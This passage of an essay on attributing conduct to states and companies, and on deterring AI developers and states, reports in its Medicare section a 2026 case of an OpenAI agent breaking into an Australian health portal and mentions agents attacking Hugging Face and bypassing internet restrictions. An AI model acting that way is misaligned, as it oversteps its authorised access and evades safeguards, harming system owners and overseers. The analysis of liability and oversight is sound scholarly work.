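In the *Tadić* case (1999), the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a weaker test, **overall control** of an organised armed group. A state has overall control if it finances and equips the group and also helps to plan and supervise its military operations. The state then answers for the group's acts whether or not it ordered each one. The tribunal's argument depended on the group being organised. An individual may need specific instructions before his act counts as the state's. If the same were required for an organised group, a state could supervise all the group's activities and escape responsibility for any act it hadn't specifically ordered.

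The International Court of Justice rejected that test in 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's genocide case against Serbia, which covered the Srebrenica massacre. It held that a state must have given instructions or exercised effective control for each operation in which the violations occurred. It said that overall control stretched the connection between a state's conduct and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". It also pointed out that the tribunal tried individuals and had no need to rule on state responsibility.

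The court's main reason was that a state is responsible only for its own conduct. This doesn't settle the dispute, which is about which conduct is the state's own. The strict test is still easier to defend for genocide, a crime of intent, because under the overall control test a state could be held responsible for genocide over killings its officials had neither ordered nor foreseen. The tribunal's worry about states hiding behind armed groups has more force when the issue is the duty to compensate victims. The court refused to vary the test with the kind of wrong, so victims of a well-supplied militia face the strict test in both cases.

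### Later adoption and failure to prevent

A state can also become responsible for conduct after it has happened. Under Article 11, conduct not otherwise attributable to a state counts as its own if, and to the extent that, the state "acknowledges and adopts" it. Merely welcoming the conduct is usually not enough.

Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act, because nobody had shown that the militants were acting for the state. Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities then approved the occupation and decided to continue it. The court held that, from that point, the occupation and the detention of the hostages were acts of Iran.

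Iran was already responsible for its authorities' failure to protect the embassy, which breached a duty of **due diligence**, the duty to take reasonable steps against harm by others. The state is responsible for its own officials' inaction, whether or not the private attack is attributed to it. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Albania was responsible because it knew, or must have known, about mines in its waters and warned nobody. The Srebrenica massacre was not Serbia's act, but the court found in 2007 that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide.

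Due diligence covers part of what the strict control test leaves out. It usually requires evidence that the state knew or should have known about the danger and could have done something about it.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the company was evaluating the agent's capabilities and had asked it to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises documents tabled in the Australian parliament. According to these documents, the agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to make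 the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public interface.

The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports.

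For the break-in to be an act of the United States, a fact of one of the following kinds would have to be true:

| Route | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Organ | A US government agency was running the agent itself |
| Delegated authority | US law had given OpenAI governmental powers, and it was using them in this run |
| Instructions or control | US officials had ordered the break-in or had effective control of the run |
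| Adoption | The US government acknowledged the break-in afterwards and adopted it as its own |

The published accounts point to none of these. OpenAI is a private company, and being incorporated in the United States does not make its conduct that of the American state. A government contract alone wouldn't change this. If a US agency had hired OpenAI to gather public Australian statistics lawfully, the commentary on Article 8 suggests that the agency would not normally have taken on the risk of a break-in. If the agency had run the same agent itself, the agent's departure from its instructions would probably not have excused the agency under Article 7. An act of state requires human conduct, which in that case would have been the officials' decision to let the agent operate on the internet.

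Due diligence is a more plausible basis for a complaint against the United States, though a weak one for the June break-in. OpenAI did not discover the break-in until August, so US officials probably could not have known about it earlier. Australia would have to argue that they should have foreseen this kind of incident. That argument is stronger for incidents after OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, because the danger was then public. Australia would also have to show a breach of international law, and states disagree about whether merely intruding on another state's server is one.

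Australia instead took the matter up with the company. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern". He also complained that OpenAI had not told the government until 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the break-in. TechRadar reports that he warned of legal consequences. The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. By December, Information Age reports, the incident had strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

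OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend." If that is true, prosecutors can make little use of the corporate attribution rules. Australia's federal offence of gaining unauthorised access to restricted data requires that somebody intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised. If no employee did, no engineer, senior manager or director is guilty, and combining what the staff knew would not establish intention. Whether the agent's own conduct can count instead is a question for the law on AI agents. Australian federal law also allows prosecutors to show that a company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, but they would need evidence about how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

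The delay in reporting is much easier to attribute to OpenAI, because people were responsible for it. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but waited almost a month before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. We don't need a theory of machine agency to say that the company knew about the incident and did not tell the agency during that time, though whether the delay broke any law is a separate question.

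When Australia knew is less obvious. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Cybersecurity staff found it about a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. A collective-knowledge rule would date Australia's knowledge of the report to 11 September, when an employee opened it. But it would have been wrong to predict from that date that Australia would protest to Altman the next day, because the people who could protest had not been told.

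### Liability without a theory of mind

Lord Reid said that a company has no mind, but he also explained how a court could convict a company. The International Law Commission called the state real, and preferred the word "attribution" to "imputation" because it avoids any suggestion that the conduct is "really" somebody else's. But the Commission also called attribution "a normative operation". On that description, a court that attributes an officer's act to Mexico decides that Mexico must answer for the act, and it can do so without learning anything about Mexico's mind.

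List argues that if groups can be responsible agents, the legal practice of holding companies liable is well founded. A company also profits from its employees' work, can supervise them, and usually has more money than they do. These are good reasons to make it pay for the harm they cause, and an individualist such as Ludwig can accept all of them. Governments likewise have reason to want one party to deal with when a foreign official injures their citizens, whatever they think about group minds.

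The rules disagree, which also makes it hard to read them as descriptions of a mind. If a court applies the collective-knowledge rule, the invented developer knew on the Friday of the release that its model was dangerous. Under any of the other three rules it did not know, even though nothing inside the company is different.

These practical reasons justify compensation better than condemnation. When a court convicts a party of a crime, it usually tells the public that the party deserves blame. A company can deserve blame only if it meets something like List's conditions for responsibility, which include reasonable access to the relevant information. The developer had that access, since anyone approving the release could have opened the bug tracker. So there is a case for blaming the developer for not looking, and the court can do so without pretending that the developer knew about the bug.

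## Whether penalties and promises make firms predictable

A court that punishes an AI developer for never opening its bug tracker also hopes that other developers will open theirs. This is deterrence, which means keeping an agent from acting by making it expect to lose more than it gains. Deterrence depends on predicting how companies respond to penalties, and the simplest prediction treats a company as a single agent that weighs losses against gains.

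### The deterrence condition

Economists write the condition as:

*p* × *F* > *G*

A penalty deters a company only if *pF* > *G*, where *p* is the chance that the authorities catch and penalise the company, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *G* is what the company gains from the offence. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) gives the example of a $1 million gain with a 25% risk of being caught. A $4 million penalty would only cancel the expected gain, so the penalty must be larger than that to deter the company.

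Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could gain €600 million by releasing a model without an evaluation that the Act requires. The highest possible fine is €1.2 billion, so the expected fine exceeds the gain only if the chance of that fine is above 50%. If the chance were 25%, the fine would have to exceed €2.4 billion, or 6% of turnover, which is more than the Commission can impose.

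Nobody knows the real chance of detection for offences of this kind, but *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only a third of corporate securities frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate draws on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after which extra scrutiny of its former clients exposed frauds that had begun earlier. If the same one-in-three chance applied to our developer, and every detected breach led to the maximum fine, the Act would deter gains of up to €400 million.

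The condition leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which a company may fear more than the fine. In *Battle for our Souls*, Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) argue from psychological research that law also deters by expressing society's condemnation, since people care about others as well as themselves. Some employees will therefore refuse to break a rule even if breaking it would be profitable. Others may break it without working out the odds, because people make most decisions by intuition.

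A company can also satisfy the condition's assumptions perfectly and still do great harm. DuPont emitted the toxic chemical PFOA for six decades, and in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) ask why litigation, regulation and reputation all failed to stop it. According to an earlier version of the paper (Shapira and Zingales 2017), the company's documents suggest that DuPont's decision to pollute was rational given reasonable estimates of the chance of detection, even if preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage to people's health.

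If this is right, an outsider with DuPont's figures could have treated the company as one profit-seeking agent and predicted that existing penalties would not deter it. One case can't show how often companies reason like this, especially a case that scholars picked because deterrence had failed so badly.

### A manager's reasons and the company's

Now suppose the chance of the maximum fine is 60%. The developer expects to lose €720 million by skipping the evaluation and to gain only €600 million, so as a single agent it would run the evaluation. But the manager who schedules the launch would gain €2 million from a bonus and a promotion by skipping it. If the Commission fines the developer, the developer has a one-in-three chance of tracing the decision to the manager, who would then lose €5 million in pay and future earnings. The manager therefore has a 20% chance of losing €5 million, which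 is an expected loss of €1 million. This is less than the €2 million gain, so the manager skips the evaluation.

Raising the company's fine doesn't change this calculation unless it changes what happens to the manager. The launch becomes a bad bet for the manager only if their own risk exceeds 40%. A company that wants to avoid the fine could try to raise the manager's risk above that level, for instance by recording who approved each launch and holding back bonuses for several years.

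Economists who treat the company as one agent argue that if the fine is high enough, the company will make its managers' interests match its own. Coffee answers that managers can hide some misconduct from the company as well as from the government, and that a company will not watch its managers closely unless the law can threaten it with a large enough penalty.

Coffee argues that most corporate crime occurs among lower and middle managers. The head office of a large company, he says, sets each division a profit target and lets the division decide how to meet it. A manager might face a 40% risk that the authorities discover an offence, but a 50% risk of dismissal for missing the target. The offence can then appeal to the manager even though it is a bad risk for the company. Coffee gives the example of engineers at Ford who tampered with cars undergoing federal emissions tests. Ford paid $7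 million in penalties. He thinks it unrealistic to suppose that senior management approved the tampering, even tacitly, because it could not have stayed hidden for long.

Coffee's evidence is mostly cases and a magazine survey, from manufacturers with many separate divisions. It may fit AI developers less well, since their chief executives often take a close interest in launches. If the chief executive decides, the relevant losses are those the chief executive faces, which may again differ from those the shareholders face.

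He also cites experiments in which businesspeople chose riskier options in small groups than alone. That tendency would make a launch committee harder to deter than its members. But the title of one study he cites, *Risky and Cautious Shifts in Group Decisions*, shows that groups can move in either direction, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a committee will take more risks than its members would.

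Conduct is still predictable. An analyst who knows the manager's bonus and prospects can forecast the launch quite well, though one who knows only the company's turnover and the size of the fine will get it wrong.

### The deterrence trap

Even a company that acts as one agent can be impossible to deter with fines, because it cannot pay more than it has. Coffee calls this the deterrence trap. His example is a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime with an 8% chance of detection. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $12.5 million, but the company can lose only $10 million. A court also cannot imprison the company, as it could a person too poor to pay.

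The trap affects small AI developers under the EU Act. Suppose a start-up with €10 million in total assets could gain €2 million from a breach that carries a 15% chance of the maximum fine, €15 million. The expected fine would be €2.25 million, enough to deter the breach if the start-up could pay in full. But the start-up can lose only €10 million, so its expected loss is €1.5 million, less than the gain. For the developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the legal maximum is likely to limit the fine long before the company's wealth does, though a disaster could cause more damage than any company could pay for.

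Coffee considers several ways round the problem, including an "equity fine", under which a convicted company issues new shares to a fund for victims. The penalty can then draw on the company's future earnings as well as its cash. He also argues for prosecuting the company and the individuals together, partly because each defendant then has a reason to give evidence against the others.

### How liability can discourage a company from policing itself

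Regulators depend on companies to find much of their own misconduct, since the companies have the records and employ the people involved. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) shows that when a company is liable for everything its employees do, a large fine can discourage it from looking.

They imagine a company that can either monitor its employees or not. Without monitoring, five employees commit an offence and the government detects each one with a probability of 1/5. With monitoring, only three commit it, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2 because the government can obtain what the company has found. If the fine for each offence is *F* and monitoring costs *M*, the company expects to pay:

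- **Without monitoring:** 5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F*
- **With monitoring:** 3 × 1/2 × *F* + *M* = 1.5*F* + *M*

The company does better by not looking, however large *F* is. In fact, doubling the fine doubles the extra 0.5*F* that monitoring costs it.

The result depends on the numbers. If monitoring cut the offences to two and raised the chance of detection only to 1/3, expected fines would fall from *F* to two-thirds of *F*. Suppose each offence does harm *h*, and the court sets *F* at 3*h*, the harm divided by the chance of detection. Monitoring would then prevent three offences, worth 3*h* to the public, but reduce the company's expected fines by only *h*. If monitoring cost 2*h*, the public would want it and the company would refuse.

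An AI developer can face the same choice about its safety tests. Searching its models for dangerous behavior prevents some harm, but it also creates records that a regulator or an injured customer may later use to show that the developer knew about the danger. Arlen and Kraakman mention a trading firm whose records and taped telephone calls gave the government evidence against it.

Arlen and Kraakman propose basing part of the penalty on whether the company monitored. If *F* is 2*M* and proper monitoring removes the fine altogether, a company pays *M* when it monitors and expects to pay 2*M* when it doesn't, so it monitors. But a company that escapes all liability does not pay for the harm that still occurs, and may carry on too much of a dangerous activity. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a mixed system, in which a company that monitors, investigates and reports still pays for the harm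 (adjusted for the chance of detection), and a company that fails to do so pays considerably more.

To enforce a duty to monitor, courts must tell real monitoring from a testing team whose findings the company ignores. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts will make mistakes, but think that even a badly defined duty will lead to some monitoring, whereas full liability may lead to none.

Their model also treats the company as one agent only in part. A single profit-maximising agent chooses how much to monitor employees, who have their own purposes and decide whether to offend. This seems a sensible compromise for a regulator too, since the board may respond to a fine roughly as one agent would, while the people who commit the offences may hardly respond.

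### Evidence from fines, inspections and publicity

The largest attempt to find out whether any of this deters companies is *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a systematic review by Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014). They searched 41 databases and other sources, found 265 eligible studies, and averaged the results of comparable ones where they had enough data. Some studies compared groups, such as inspected and uninspected companies, and reported the difference, measured in standard deviations. Others reported a correlation between the amount of enforcement and the amount of offending. In the table, which covers studies of companies at a single point in time, a positive number means less offending.

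| Intervention | Measure | Effect sizes | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | difference | 5 | 0.021 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | correlation | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | difference | 5 | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy | correlation | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy | difference | 8 | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Several types together | correlation | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

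Punishment alone had no reliable effect. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a large effect on one measure and none on the other. Simpson and colleagues speculate that beyond some point, more regulation provokes defiance. A simpler possibility is that agencies inspect the companies they already suspect, which would make inspections and offences correlated even if inspections reduce offences.

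Across companies, individuals and geographic areas, 16 of the 25 average effects pointed towards deterrence, but only four of those were statistically significant. Simpson and colleagues say none of the effects was strong, although one, 0.871, is large by the usual convention. Most of the averages were based on fewer than ten studies. Studies without control variables and non-experimental studies were also more likely to find deterrence, which is a reason to distrust the positive results.

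Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders usually face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm done. A perfectly rational company would often offend under those conditions. The review's weak results for punishment could therefore mean either that companies don't respond to penalties or that they respond rationally to penalties that are too small or too unlikely to deter them.

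A later analysis by the same group, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), was a little more encouraging. It combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single type of intervention that significantly reduced offending by companies, while combinations of several types had a consistent effect. The criminologist John Braithwaite (*In Search of Donald Campbell*, 2016) found these conclusions credible within limits and thought inspections seemed to matter most. He was not a neutral reader, because the analysis supports the mixed approach to regulation that he has long advocated.

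Combinations may work better because they reach different people. A fine falls on the shareholders, an inspection worries the plant manager, and a prosecution threatens an executive. This is a guess that the studies did not test, but we'd expect it if companies are only partly single agents.

The best-designed of the newer studies, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), examines the effect of publicity. In 2009 the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about facilities that broke safety rules, using a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise. Facilities just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike except for the publicity, so comparing them comes close to an experiment. Johnson found that after a press release, other facilities complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. A summary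 by the American Economic Association reports 73% fewer violations at other companies within about three miles.

As the deterrence condition assumes, the other companies changed their conduct after learning of a risk, without having been fined or inspected themselves. Johnson's evidence suggests that they feared costly reactions from their workers. AI developers also depend on staff who would be hard to replace, so publicity might affect these firms strongly. But a factory accident injures the workers themselves, whereas an unsafe model mostly endangers other people, and the developer's staff may own shares that rise with a successful launch.

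### Whether AI developers do what they say

Fines for AI developers are too new to have produced much evidence, so forecasters often rely on what the companies promise. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including on testing, security and vulnerability reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

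A company scored zero if it had disclosed nothing that earned points, so some companies with zeros may have good security that they prefer not to describe. Still, a forecaster who assumed that all 16 companies would visibly keep the same promises would have been wrong about many of them. A chief executive who signs a promise commits the company in public, but the work falls to security teams and product managers who may have received no instructions or budget for it.

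OpenAI's board crisis shows that even a formal decision by a company's highest body may not predict what the company will do. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Over 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days of the dismissal, the company had agreed to take Altman back under a largely new board.

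On Peter French's account, Altman's dismissal was OpenAI's own decision, because the people with authority to make it had followed the company's structure. Anyone who forecast from that structure would have expected him to stay dismissed. A better forecast needed to consider what the staff and Microsoft wanted and could do. The board did not give a safety dispute as its reason, though people sometimes describe the episode as safety losing to profit. The episode does show that for several days OpenAI had no single position for an outsider to predict, and that its staff could overrule its board.

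Anthropic, by contrast, changed its policy without a visible split. The company had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

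Treating the pledge as a fixed rule would have led to a bad forecast. A forecaster would have done better by assuming that Anthropic wanted to stay among the leading developers and would drop rules that got in the way. Under the definition that Jørgensen and colleagues use, an agent differs from a script because it replaces rules that no longer serve its goal. So evidence that a company is a single agent can be a reason to trust its promises less, unless it would lose something by breaking them.

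A company that cared only about revenue would have reason to drop the pledge, and so would one that believed the world is safer with a cautious developer at the frontier, so we can't infer the company's goal from the change. The two would behave differently if every rival stopped, because the cautious developer should then be willing to stop too, but nobody has yet been able to observe that situation.

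Six months later, both companies paused some of their work. OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares the company's latest models for release, and a delay to its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round its internet restrictions. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models.

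Anthropic had dropped its general pledge but still paused when something went wrong. The pauses count against reading the February change as a decision never to slow down. They are also fairly easy to explain by treating each company as one agent. A developer whose systems have just broken into other people's computers has strong reasons to stop and repair its controls, whether it worries about safety, lawsuits or new laws. But each company chose what to pause and when to resume, and both acted after incidents, so the pauses offer little reassurance to a regulator who wants a pause before the first serious incident.

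### Oversight that relies less on prediction

A regulator that can't forecast a developer's behavior can still try to find out what the developer is doing. One way is an outside audit, the approach of SB 315 in Illinois, which compares a company's conduct with its duties or published plans. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the company is a group agent. If the company's safety plan requires a test before each launch, the auditor can ask for the results and check whether each test came before its launch.

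An audit may still come too late to stop a launch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that AI companies embed evaluators from outside organisations, and committed Anthropic to doing so. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reported that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could see a test fail and ask the next day why the launch date had not moved. That would have helped with the launch manager in our example, whose reasons outsiders could not see.

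Whistleblower protection makes use of the same internal divisions that weaken fines. When a manager hides a failed test from the directors, the engineer who ran it still knows. The law can forbid the company to punish the engineer for speaking, and Arlen and Kraakman mention American statutes that also pay people who report insider trading or fraud against the government. There is reason not to expect too much from this, because Coffee reports research showing that employees are loyal mainly to their immediate work group, speak frankly within it, and filter what they tell their superiors. The engineers who know most about a dangerous model have often spent a year on the team that built it, so they may be reluctant to report it.

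All these methods also need some cooperation from the company. Shapira and Zingales attribute the failure to deter DuPont partly to the company's control over most of the information. Arlen and Kraakman warn that companies often withhold important facts from outside monitors and may secretly bargain with them to look less hard or cover up what they find. Arthur Andersen, whose collapse exposed so many frauds, was an outside auditor. A company that voluntarily admits evaluators can also send them away, much as it can withdraw a pledge to pause.

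The law can make cooperation compulsory. The deterrence condition then applies again, but it is easier to meet. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can impose the same maximum fine on a provider that refuses it documents or access to a model, or gives it misleading information. A refusal is obvious to the Commission, whereas a skipped evaluation may never come to light. If refusal reliably brought the maximum fine, our developer would refuse only to protect something worth more than €1.2 billion. It would do better to hand over documents that leave out the worst results. The Commission would probably not notice unless somebody who had seen those results told it, such as an embedded evaluator whom the company could not remove.

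## Whether states can be predicted well enough to deter them

The European Commission can order an AI developer to hand over its test results, but nobody can give the United States or China such an order. A government that wants to stop another from doing something often has to threaten it and predict its response. Analysts usually make these predictions by treating the other state as one agent. In a RAND model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work), for example, the outcome depends on a strategic choice about whether to speed up, made by weighing the advantage of being first against the risks.

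### Three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis

The political scientist Graham Allison (1968) made the classic case against treating a state as a single agent in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He argued that a government is a conglomerate of large organisations and political actors rather than one rational decision-maker. In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade, and within a week the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Allison explained the crisis with three models.

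The **rational-actor model** explains each state's actions by what it stood to gain. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach America from its own territory, and putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba was a cheap way to catch up. For the United States, a blockade was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an air strike, and it left the next move to Khrushchev. The model predicts that a state becomes less likely to act as it expects to lose more by acting, and anyone who makes a threat relies on this.

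The **organisational model** explains a state's actions by the routines of its organisations. The Soviets shipped the missiles in great secrecy, then built the sites without camouflage and in a layout that American analysts recognised from photographs of the Soviet Union. A rational deceiver would hardly do both. Allison argued that the construction crews built the sites as they always had. Similarly, when American officials asked about a small air strike, the air force offered a large one based on its existing plans for war with Cuba. On this model, an organisation will do tomorrow roughly what it does today, even if its leaders have changed their minds.

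On the **bargaining model**, policy comes out of a contest among officials with different jobs and interests, and may be one that none of them would have chosen. Kennedy at first leaned towards an air strike, as the military chiefs did. His brother Robert and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, came to favour the blockade, and Kennedy trusted them more than he trusted the chiefs. To predict the decision, a forecaster would have had to know who was taking part, what each wanted and how much influence each had.

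Allison explained the crisis knowing how it had ended, and it is much easier to find the routine or quarrel that produced an outcome afterwards than beforehand. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that even the 1999 edition of Allison's book neither explains the crisis nor resolves the first edition's conceptual problems. But the models can be a useful warning without being complete theories. Analysts are likely to use the rational-actor model most when they know least about a foreign government, because it requires the least information.

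### Wendt's case for the state as a person

The international-relations theorist Alexander Wendt defends the habit that Allison attacked. In *The state as person in international theory* (2004), he points out that calling states "actors" ascribes to them qualities we associate first with human beings, such as rationality, interests and beliefs. Nearly everyone in his field does this. He considers whether a state is an intentional system, an organism and even a conscious being. His case for the first resembles List and Pettit's case for group agents, since he too resists reducing the group to its individual members.

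A reply, *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), doubts that any state is in practice the perfect corporate agent that Wendt describes, and adds that such a state would be suspect. The second point seems right. If a state's courts, ministries and citizens never pursued conflicting aims, that would probably be because the state punished any that tried. Wendt could accept this and answer that human beings are not perfectly unified either. His argument, if it works, shows that a state can have intentions, but not that an outsider can work out what they are or that every part of the state will act on them.

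### How likely a threat has to be

Suppose that a state would gain 10 from some action if a rival's threat turned out to be empty, and would lose 30 if the rival carried it out. Holding back gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the probability that the state gives to the threat being carried out, the action is worth:

10 × (1 − *p*) − 30 × *p* = 10 − 40*p*

This is negative when *p* is above 25%, so the state holds back if it thinks the threat is more than 25% likely to be carried out. The calculation is similar for a company facing a fine, but the company's *p* depends mostly on detection, whereas the state's *p* is its belief about another government's resolve.

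With these numbers, deterrence requires a fairly exact forecast. A state will act if it puts the threat at 20% but not if it puts it at 30%. A forecaster who can't tell which of these the state believes can't predict what it will do, even with perfect knowledge of its preferences.

Other threats can deter even when predictions are much less accurate. If the state would lose 10,000 instead of 30, it holds back whenever it thinks the threat is more than about 0.1% likely to be carried out. The forecaster then hardly needs to know *p*, or whether the prize is worth 5 or 20. A rough ordering of the state's preferences is enough, namely that it would like the prize but would much rather go without it than be destroyed. This is why nuclear deterrence can work between governments that understand each other badly. An ordering is also enough if the threat is practically certain to be carried out,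 because then even a modest punishment outweighs the prize.

The calculation also assumes that a state loses nothing by waiting. When Egypt attacked Israel in 1973, President Anwar Sadat knew that Israel was militarily stronger but found it intolerable to leave Sinai in Israeli hands. If our state loses 15 by holding back, it will act unless 10 − 40*p* is below −15, which requires a *p* above 62.5%. Even a *p* of 60% would therefore fail to deter it, though 30% was enough to deter a state that lost nothing by waiting.

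### When any of three agencies can act

Suppose the state has an army, an intelligence service and a cyber command, each able to take the forbidden action alone. If each holds back with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold back is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. For the state as a whole to hold back 90% of the time, each agency would have to do so about 96.5% of the time.

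Independence is a strong assumption. If the agencies always reach the same conclusion from the same intelligence, they all hold back 90% of the time. The decision procedure matters more. With independent judgments, the state holds back 97% of the time if two of the three agencies must favor acting before it acts, and 99.9% of the time if all three must. So a divided state can be easier or harder to deter than its parts, depending on whether its agencies can block one another or act alone.

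On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. Khrushchev was by then looking for a way out of the crisis, so a forecaster who reasoned only about him would not have expected the attack. Kennedy chose not to retaliate, but he might have done so if he had seen the attack as a decision by the Soviet Union acting as a single agent.

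Divisions can also weaken the state that makes the threat. Suppose three offices must all approve a retaliatory strike, and each would approve with an independent probability of 0.6. The strike would happen only about 22% of the time. If a rival with the payoffs of 10 and 30 knew this, it would go ahead, even though each office would probably approve retaliation.

### The historical record of deterrence

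In *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett examined 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state openly threatened another's ally or client and the defender threatened to fight back. They counted deterrence as successful in 31, or 57%. The defender's possession of nuclear weapons seemed to make little difference, but deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and military ties to the state it was protecting.

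In *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable* (1990), Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined Huth and Russett's 54 cases and accepted only about ten as real tests of deterrence. In most of the others, they found no good evidence that the supposed attacker meant to attack or that the defender had tried to deter it. If nobody planned an attack, deterrence can't explain why none happened. Huth and Russett defended their coding, and the two sides never agreed on a list of cases.

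The disagreement could change the success rate a great deal. If no attack was coming in 20 of the 31 successes, deterrence worked in 11 of the remaining 34 cases, or 32%. But the list is also biased in the other direction, because it contains only open crises and omits cases in which a standing threat deterred a government from starting one. The record is therefore good evidence that deterrence often fails after a crisis has begun, but we can learn very little from it about how often deterrence works overall.

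### How well anyone forecasts states

Even with a perfect list of past cases, we would still have to forecast the next one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. About 15% of the outcomes they had called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they had called certain did not.

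Tetlock later found that some people do much better. In forecasting tournaments run by the US intelligence community's research agency from 2011 to 2015, his best volunteers were consistently accurate on questions about topics such as elections, treaties and border clashes. They updated their forecasts often and made fine distinctions between probabilities. But most of the questions closed within a year, and Tetlock has said that expert accuracy in his earlier study fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. A government deciding whether to threaten a rival's AI programme would want to know how the rival will behave in a crisis that may be years away and unlike any earlier one.

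The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita tried to improve on expert judgment with a formal model of bargaining. Area specialists estimate what each influential person or faction wants, how much they care and how much power they have, and a computer works out who can push whom towards which compromise. The CIA used the model, and Stanley Feder, an analyst there, reported in 1995 that the model's forecasts were right about 90% of the time. He also reported that the agency's ordinary analysis was right about as often but gave vaguer forecasts.

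*The European Union Decides* (Thomson, Stokman and colleagues, 2006) provided a more independent check by comparing several models on 162 disputed issues in EU law-making. Bueno de Mesquita's model was less accurate than a simple average of the participants' positions, weighted by their power and by how much they cared. This suggests that much of the forecasting success comes from the specialists' information rather than the theory of bargaining. Such information is also easier to get about EU negotiations than about a rival state's defence ministry.

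These results favour Allison over the rational-actor model, but only for people with good sources. An analyst who knows the factions in a foreign government can forecast from them. Without that knowledge, an analyst may do best with a crude assumption about what the state wants, as long as nothing important depends on small differences in probability.

### Language models as heads of state

Researchers can also forecast a crisis by simulating it. War games with experienced officials are slow and expensive, so they have begun using language models to play the leaders.

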